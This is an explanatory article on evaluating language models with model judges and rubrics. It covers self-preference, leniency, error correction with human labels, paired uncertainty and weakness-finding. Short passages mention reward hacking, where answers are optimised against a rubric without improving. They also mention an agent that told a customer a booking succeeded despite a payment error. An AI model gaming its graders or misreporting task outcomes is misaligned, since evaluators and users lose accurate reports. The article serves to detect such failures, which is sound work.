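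A panel of judges removes self-preference completely only if every model benefits from it equally. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the benefits were unequal. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's verdict on itself puts Sonnet ahead, with an average of 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. Where possible, judges should come from families that have no model in the comparison.

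Different models may share preferences that people don't have. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), model judges scored model-written feedback on student work higher than experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. Using a different model as the judge did not remove the bias. This bias matters most when an evaluation compares models with people.

### Principles that favour their author

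A model can also favour its own family through the principles it writes. Suppose a family of models usually ends medical answers with a list of warning signs. If one of these models writes a rubric for answers about treating burns, it may include "lists the warning signs" and give it a high weight. Switching to a judge from another family won't remove this bias, because any judge that applies the rubric correctly will reward the first family's habit.

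Separating the two effects requires varying the rubric's author and the judge independently. Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts, and each also writes rubrics and acts as a judge. The table gives invented figures for A's lead over B with each combination of rubric author and judge.

| | A judges | B judges |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the rubric | 8 | 4 |
| B writes the rubric | 5 | 1 |

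Changing the judge from B to A adds 4 points to A's lead, whichever model wrote the rubric. Changing the rubric's author from B to A adds 3 points. A's true lead can't be read from the table, because measuring it requires expert rubrics and human verdicts.

No published study appears to have run this experiment to measure self-preference. Some have changed only the rubric's author or only the judge, and measured something else. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed the rubric's author. Agreement with human preferences was 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from a small Qwen model, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with Gemini's own. These results don't show whether Gemini's rubrics favoured its own answers. *GenRubric* kept the rubric writers and replaced the judge. The trained writers still outperformed the untrained ones, but this result doesn't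 show whose answers benefited either.

The nearest evidence comes from models that write whole tests. In *Silencer* (2025), models generally did better on benchmarks they had written. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates the bias of the model that writes the test from the bias of the model that scores it, and the same design would suit rubrics. In Lin's study, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared all the rubrics, but answers from the related model GPT-5.6 Luna scored no higher than Claude's. This is only a small counterexample, because the study had one rubric author and most rubrics included official answers, which left little room for such a bias to appear.

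Writing the rubric before reading the answers stops the author from fitting it to a favourite answer, but a model can still write a rubric that rewards what its model family usually does. It is safer to combine drafts from several families and have an expert remove principles that reward a habit rather than how well an answer meets the user's need.

### Leniency and uneven accuracy

A judge's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models if it raises every model's score equally, but it can hide differences near the top of a scale. If two answers deserve 4 and 5 out of 5 and the judge adds a point wherever it can, both get 5. Judges can differ greatly in strictness, as the essay-scoring results showed.

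Missing information is one cause of bias. When Lin removed the official answers from the rubrics, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The wording of a rubric may also cause bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge gave the top level for factuality to 70 of 117 answers, while people gave it to 50 of 120. Another judge rarely used that level. The researchers suggest that judges and people read absolute phrases such as "Entirely accurate" differently.

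Having a judge grade answers of known quality can show whether it is lenient. Lin's judges gave blank answers zero in all 432 gradings and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average. An evaluator should also include answers of middling quality, since very good and very bad answers are easy to score. A judge may be lenient on one principle and strict on another, so subtracting the same constant from every score may not correct its bias.

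A judge that is more accurate on some subjects than others can rank two models in the wrong order, even if it has no preference for either. Suppose model X gives the better answer on 60% of mathematics prompts and model Y on 65% of law prompts, with equal numbers of each. Y is slightly better overall, because X gives the better answer on only 47.5% of all prompts. A judge that is always right about mathematics but guesses about law will pick X on 60% of the mathematics prompts and about 50% of the law prompts. That averages 55%, so the judge will rank X first.

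Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 both agreed with people on about 84% of MT-Bench's chat comparisons, ignoring ties, but on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, Llama was right 66% of the time and Claude 96%. This is probably because a judge can check only what it knows or can work out. Without an answer key, Lin's judges still separated good from bad answers on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions that required the key, the differences between scores shrank to about a third of their former size.

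This is another reason to check a judge's accuracy in each subject and to add verified facts to the rubric where the judge is weak.

### When the rubric alone predicts the verdict

A verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested how well verdicts could be predicted from the criterion alone. Qwen2.5-7B judged four models' answers against physicians' criteria from HealthBench. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

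The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88. This measure averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing scores 0.50. Plain accuracy would be misleading because always predicting the more common verdict is right 78% to 89% of the time.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, so the result does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others. For example, most answers will fail one that requires an exact drug dose. Other HealthBench criteria describe bad behaviour, which most answers avoid, so the verdict is usually "not met". Consistent with this, words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria with "not met" verdicts.

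A second experiment tested the judge more directly by having another model write one answer that satisfied a criterion and one that violated it. Over 493 such pairs, the judge gave the right verdict on both answers in only 38%. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44% and got both wrong in 18%. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers checked them by hand. The judge is also a small, old model, so these figures shouldn't be applied to current models without repeating the test.

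If a judge decides some verdicts from the criterion alone, those verdicts are the same for every model, which shrinks the differences between models. Suppose model A meets 80% of criteria and model B meets 60%. A judge that ignores the answers on a random half of the criteria will report a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

### Whether explicit principles reduce bias

Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked yes/no criteria than when they compared two answers directly. Both groups of judges had the same criteria, so the improvement came from how they applied them. Judges that gave each answer one overall score did about as well as those that checked each criterion.

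In Lin's results, judges given full rubrics showed no bias towards length or model family. But removing the written criteria and keeping the official answers made no measurable difference to the grading. The judges were relying mostly on the official answers, so the results may not apply to open-ended prompts, which don't have them.

In Ansari and colleagues' study, self-preference was 1.22 places with five stated criteria and 1.26 without them. The criteria were broad, including accuracy and completeness, and the instructions allowed judges to rank the answers differently from their own scores. Putting general criteria in the prompt is therefore not enough to remove self-preference. The study did not test having a program calculate the ranking from the verdicts.

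Principles can also introduce bias. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that rubrics improved judges' accuracy on ordinary cases but reduced it on cases built to mislead them. Some of those cases relied on gaps in the criteria. In others, judges gave similar scores on every dimension even when an answer was clearly weaker on one. Judging each dimension separately can reduce this problem.

Self-preference also depends on the subject of the criterion. On HealthBench, it was stronger on criteria that concern communication or emergency referrals, or that penalise bad behaviour, than on criteria about accuracy. On the simple-instruction tests, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. Evaluators who do this should check which criteria they are removing, because judges may also disagree about the ones that matter most.

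### Answers optimised against a rubric

An answer can score higher under a rubric without being better. If a developer generates many drafts of each answer and keeps the highest-scoring one, some of the drafts kept will be ones the judge overrated. As Goodhart's law predicts, training a model against a rubric can have a similar effect, called reward hacking. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that reward hacking can be severe when a model is trained on noisy scores for each step of its reasoning.

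An evaluator can look for the resulting bias by keeping some principles private and scoring the same answers with a rubric from a different author. If a model's lead disappears under the second rubric, people should compare its answers directly with those of competing models.

### Human spot checks

People can detect biases that all the judges share if the sample is large enough. Suppose experts check 100 comparisons between models A and B and find 20 wrong verdicts, 15 in A's favour and 5 in B's. If errors were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A split of 12 to 8 would be only weak evidence of bias, so a check of this size can detect only a strong bias.

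The sample should include comparisons on which all the judges agreed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that different kinds of judge often made the same mistakes, so reviewing only their disagreements would miss these errors. The sample should also cover every subject and include enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The experts should see the answers in random order, without the models' names or the judge's verdict, so that they do not repeat the judge's bias.

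## Comparing models and reporting where each falls short

Human labels can also measure how often a judge is wrong about each model, which lets an evaluator correct the models' scores.

### The comparison from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two models, A and B, gives better advice on minor injuries.

1. **Choose the prompts.** Draw them at random from the questions that real users ask, with enough in each subject that the results will mention. Reserve a second set for confirming weaknesses. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter.
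2. **Store the answers.** Give both models the same prompts, and record each model's exact version, instructions and settings. Keep refusals and answers that break off, because dropping them favours the model that fails more often.
3. **Freeze the judge and the rubric.** Try them on practice answers first, then save them as a numbered version.
4. **Score the answers.** Hide the models' names and keep the verdict on every principle. A pairwise judge should see each pair in both orders.
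5. **Label a random sample of each model's answers.** People apply the same rubric without seeing the judge's verdicts.
6. **Estimate the difference between the models.** Correct it for the judge's errors and calculate its uncertainty.
7. **List possible weaknesses.** Test each one on the reserved prompts.
8. **Report the result.** Include the evidence that the judge was fit for the task.

### Accurate judges that rank models badly

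Evaluators often choose a judge by its accuracy on single pairs of answers, such as its score on RewardBench. That accuracy shows how often the judge errs, but not which models benefit from the errors. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested judges by how they rank models. It used 48 judges: ten language models, each prompted in four ways, and eight scalar reward models. Every judge scored 63 models' answers to the same 500 prompts.

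The researchers compared each judge's ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.83, meaning it put about 8.5% of model pairs in the wrong order. A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. Judges with higher RewardBench accuracy were not always better at ranking models.

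How the researchers asked for a judgement mattered almost as much as the choice of judge. Asking for a score from 0 to 100, or for a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", generally worked better than asking the judge to compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model, except when GPT-4o was the judge.

Gera and colleagues also found two traits that accuracy on pairs does not measure. First, some judges exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to choose it more than 90% of the time. This distorts the size of the gap but not the order, and judges that exaggerated more tended to produce better rankings. The second trait, bias for or against particular models, was associated with worse rankings. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which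 was 27th in the human ranking and typically 38th in the judges' rankings.

These correlations are probably higher than an evaluator would get when comparing a few strong models. The 63 models varied widely in quality, and the published top scores use each judge's best combination of prompt and averaging method. The human votes also came from different prompts.

### What happens when the judge changes

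*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* gave judges the same answers that people voted on, which removes the last of these problems. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine models, seeing each pair in both orders. The median tau was 0.67, although the researchers had predicted low agreement on single pairs but stable rankings, with a median above 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 |
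|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The first two rows show that a judge can often disagree with individual voters and still rank models much as voters do. Individual votes are noisy, and the judges could declare ties, which the researchers had excluded from the votes.

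The two larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small Haiku did. Voters may give more weight to presentation and the larger models to correctness, but the study did not test this. A high tau here means a judge shares the voters' preferences, so tau is a poor guide for measuring accuracy. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result.

Collecting more verdicts helped only when the judge already agreed with people. The researchers looked at 23 pairs of models where voters clearly preferred one. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' winner on 22 of them. On eight pairs, it took a sample of 50 or more human votes to identify the winner as reliably. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reliably pick the winner on eight pairs, and Luna failed on 16.

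An evaluator without human labels might repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. This caught many of Luna's errors. Alone, Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right. Requiring Haiku to agree left eight conclusions, seven of them right, but 15 pairs then had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one where both were wrong. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of either of the two best judges alone.

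How much the choice of judge matters depends on the task. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on which of five judges scored them, but on another benchmark, MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models identically. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that the rank correlation between judges and human panels on marketing ideas was typically no higher than 0.35, and it advises against using such judges to rank models on that task.

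The best judge on one benchmark may do worse on another. Norman and colleagues found that judges ranked differently on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. On the harder JudgeBench, three of 16 judges reversed their verdicts at least 2.4 times as often when the order of the answers was swapped, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often. Evaluators should therefore test candidate judges on answers like those they plan to compare.

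*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) proposes estimating each judge's reliability while ranking the models, without using human labels. This may help detect an erratic judge, but not a bias that the judges share.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Human labels allow a direct correction. Suppose a judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a model's true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

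$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term covers good answers that the judge passes, and the second covers bad answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct disease rates for errors in a diagnostic test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human-labelled answers.

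Suppose the judge passes 70% of A's answers and 60% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 70% | 60% |
| Corrected, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 for both | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Corrected, with specificity of only 0.50 on A's answers | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In the second row, A's lead grows from 10 points to 14.3. The denominator, here $0.90 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.70$, is Youden's $J$. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed gap is $J$ times the true one, so errors make the models look more alike without changing their order.

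In the last row, the judge passes half of A's bad answers, perhaps because A's mistakes sound more convincing. A's true pass rate is then 50%, and B is the better model. The observed scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires human labels.

A judge that scores answers on a graded scale can rank two models wrongly even when it treats both alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that judging all models the same way is enough to recover their true ranking with two score levels, but not with three or more. Suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3 points, and the judge gives every 2-point answer only 1. Model C's answers always deserve 2 points. Model D's deserve 3 points on 40% of prompts and 1 point on the rest, for an average of 1.8. C is better, but the judge gives C an average of 1.0 and D an average of 1.8.

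### Why each model needs its own labels

Labelling is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on a new set of answers if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when they change.

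Fiedler compared two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers, so the judged difference could be checked against the true one. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points according to one judge, Mistral Large.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
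| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Qwen wrongly came out ahead on the raw scores, and the shared correction made the error much worse. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked well supported. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also rated Qwen higher, so the error did not come from a judge favoring its own model family.

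Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the correction divides by $J$ and a small $J$ magnifies every sampling error. The shared correction was also misleading in mathematics, where it gave Qwen a definite lead although the models were almost equal. This happened even though the judge's $J$ was moderate for both models and the difference between the two values was not statistically clear.

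Prediction-powered inference does better by starting from the human labels and using the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}$ is the pass rate that people gave a sample of the model's answers, $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the main set. Suppose people pass 66% of the sample, and the judge passes 74% of the sample but 70% of the main set, apparently because the sample is a little easier. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the estimate is $66 + 0.75 \times (70-74) = 63\%$. The method chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the variance. When the judge is poor, $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate stays close to the human result.

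The method identified the right winner in biology, but its estimate was too high, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true value. The method also requires a labelled sample that resembles the rest of the answers. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when the two sets differ, so the evaluator should draw the sample at random rather than label only the cases that look interesting.

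The benefit of starting from human labels is clear in the example where A's true pass rate is 50%. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of A's answers, while people label another 200 and find 100 of them good.

| Estimate of A's pass rate | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 70% | ±2.8 points |
| Correction formula | 50% | ±16.0 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.4 |

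The raw score has the narrowest interval but is 20 points too high. The correction formula gives the right figure but is less precise than the human labels on their own, because $J$ is only 0.40. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of further answers, the formula's interval would narrow only to about ±14 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. With a judge this weak, the evaluator should spend the remaining budget on more human labels or find a better judge.

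### Calculating uncertainty from paired differences

Both models answer the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for any model. An evaluator who treats the two sets of scores as unrelated counts this shared difficulty as uncertainty about the difference. It is better to subtract the scores prompt by prompt. If $d_k$ is A's score minus B's on prompt $k$, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of these differences over $n$ prompts, then

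$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the 1,000 prompts divide as follows.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 520 | 180 |
| **A fails** | 80 | 220 |

Model A passes 700 of 1,000 prompts and model B passes 600, so A leads by 10 points. The difference is zero on the 740 prompts where both models pass or both fail. The standard error of the lead is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of ±3.1 points. Treating the two models' scores as independent would give ±4.2.

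This interval describes how much the observed lead might change with a different sample of prompts. It does not account for the judge's errors, and in the example where the judge misses A's mistakes, B is actually ahead.

Fiedler handles both kinds of uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each prompt together. It resamples the labelled answers in the same way, repeats the entire calculation, and records the corrected difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. If several prompts come from one conversation or document, the program should draw them as a group, because they are likely to share difficulties.

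### Turning lost comparisons into a list of weaknesses

Liu and colleagues did not say how to turn the principles from lost comparisons into a reliable list of weaknesses. Simply counting them would mostly identify the principles the GRM uses most often.

Suppose model A loses 400 of 1,000 pairwise comparisons with model B. The evaluator first merges principles that differ only in wording, such as "clear" and "easy to follow", and keeps the original texts so that others can check the merges. It merges two principles only if the same answers would pass and fail both. It then counts how often each merged principle appears in the 400 lost comparisons and in all 1,000.

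| Principle | Comparisons A lost | All comparisons | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 360 | 900 | 40% |
| Factual accuracy | 210 | 500 | 42% |
| Asks for missing information | 42 | 60 | 70% |
| Cites a source | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The rubric included clarity in 90% of A's losses and 90% of its wins, so there is no evidence that A is unclear. A lost far more often than usual when the rubric included asking for missing information, so this is a plausible weakness. The result for citing a source rests on five comparisons. Even if a principle had no connection to A's performance, A would lose at least four out of five comparisons about 9% of the time, so a long list of rare principles will contain several false findings.

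Even the 70% figure does not prove that A fails to ask for information. The principle appears mainly on vague prompts, and A may lose those for some other reason. The evaluator therefore needs a verdict on the principle itself, from a separate call that does not reveal the overall winner. A GRM that writes its principles after reading the answers may also mention missing information only when one of the answers asks for it, so the count would leave out the vague prompts on which neither model asked.

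Both problems call for a test on new prompts. The evaluator fixes the wording of the principle, selects 200 reserved prompts that lack necessary information, and has the judge check every answer. If model A asks for the information on 70 prompts and model B on 120, their rates are 35% and 60%. A person should also check some of the prompts to confirm that asking was the right response. Because the evaluator chose the principle before seeing the new answers, the result is no longer inflated by the search through hundreds of candidate principles.

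The list covers only weaknesses relative to B. If both models give the same wrong advice about burns, they will not differ on accuracy, and the error may never appear on the list. Finding it requires checking each answer against a fixed standard.

A published test of Liu and colleagues' proposal with a GRM is hard to find, although several methods do related work. Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck extract principles or differences from comparisons. *CRAFT* (2026) comes closer to producing a finished list of weaknesses. It starts with prompts that already have rubrics, turns each prompt and its rubric into a description of the required abilities, and groups these descriptions into a tree. It then measures the model at every branch, which avoids the mistake of counting only failures. A developer might learn that a model is weak at setting up equations, which is more useful than learning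 that its average in mathematics is low.

*TIDE* (2026) includes a prompt for using a language model to identify abilities that a tested model lacks. The prompt contains examples of instructions the tested model handled badly and others it handled well, with reference answers. The successes help rule out features common to all the instructions. But a language model can write a plausible explanation for a chance pattern, so its suggestions still need confirmation on new instructions.

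*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test items by which models pass and fail them, without starting from written principles. The groups suggest shared weaknesses and can reveal patterns that nobody thought to put in a rubric, though someone still has to work out what the items in a group have in common. In tests of attacks on AI agents, the success rate according to a language-model judge differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate found by running the actions, so a list of weaknesses based on the judge's verdicts would have been almost useless.

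### RubricForge: a rubric learned from checked outcomes

An agent that books flights or changes orders leaves a record of its actions, and a program can often check whether it succeeded. Running that check on a live system may be slow, or unsafe because it could issue a real refund. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, a method that uses past outcomes to write a rubric for a judge that will later see only the record.

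The method revises a judge's rubric without changing the judge's weights. It starts with a general rubric, which the judge applies to records with known outcomes. A language model then reads the cases the judge got wrong and revises the rubric. The revision must describe signs visible in the record, such as an error message from a booking tool. The method keeps the version that makes the judge's verdicts best match the outcomes on a separate validation set, then freezes it.

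Quinn and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge. The test had 62 records, with 10 successes and 52 failures.

| | General rubric | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 |
| Successes wrongly failed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |

With the learned rubric, the number of failed tasks wrongly marked as passes fell from nine to six. That is a drop of one third, although the paper emphasises a drop of about half. The difference is three records, and one at least this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A judge that marked every record as a failure would have been 83.9% accurate.

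Both versions recognised only two of the ten successes, so RubricForge's sensitivity was 0.20. Its specificity was 0.88, giving a $J$ of about 0.08. The correction formula would turn a one-point error in the observed pass rate into an error of about 12 points in the corrected rate. A judge that misses most successes cannot measure how often two agents succeed, even if passing a broken agent is worse than failing a working one, as Quinn and colleagues argue. Their argument may hold when deciding whether to release an agent.

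On WebShop, a set of shopping tasks with graded outcomes, the learned rubric ranked the results slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.37. But its scores were less accurate, differing from the true scores by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29.

One of the three corrected cases shows that the criterion a judge names may be a poor explanation of the failure. A booking tool returned the message "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. RubricForge's judge correctly failed the record but gave failed authentication as the main reason, although the obvious problem was the payment. Someone who compiled weaknesses from these verdicts would have told the developer to fix the login step.

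Removing the criteria one at a time was more informative. Wrong passes rose from six to seven without the criterion that the agent must fulfil the request, and fell to five without the one on tool errors. Removing any of the other three changed nothing. These differences are too small to rank the criteria, but the same test on a larger set would show which ones affect the result. Learning a rubric from checked outcomes remains promising, but it needs testing with a stronger judge and many more successful records.

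### What to report

Fiedler recommends reporting whether the scores are corrected, how many labels the correction used, whether the models shared those labels, and which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. *Creativity Benchmark* adds that evaluators should publish the scores on each criterion, because a rubric that rewards brevity and structure will favour models that write that way. The main entries for the injury-advice comparison might read as follows.

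| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model gives acceptable advice more often, on 1,000 questions drawn from user requests? |
| Judge and rubric | Exact judge version and settings, rubric version 2, no model from the judge's family in the comparison |
| Raw result | A 70%, B 60%, paired difference 10 ± 3.1 points |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity 0.90 on both models; specificity 0.50 on A and 0.80 on B, from 200 labelled answers each |
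| Corrected result | A 50 ± 6.4%, B 57 ± 5.2% |
| Conclusion | The raw lead for A is unreliable, and the data do not settle which model is better |
| Confirmed weakness | A asks for missing information on 35% of vague prompts, B on 60% |

The conclusion is cautious because the corrected difference is 7 points, with an interval of about ±8 if the two estimates are independent. More labels could settle the ranking, but choosing whichever correction gives the clearest winner would not.

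The same entries help a reader assess a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results. When a score comes from a model grader, the reader should look for how often the grader agreed with people on the new model's answers, and for separate figures on how often it wrongly passed an answer and how often it wrongly failed one. Agreement measured on an earlier model's answers is weaker evidence, because the new model may make mistakes that the grader is worse at detecting.
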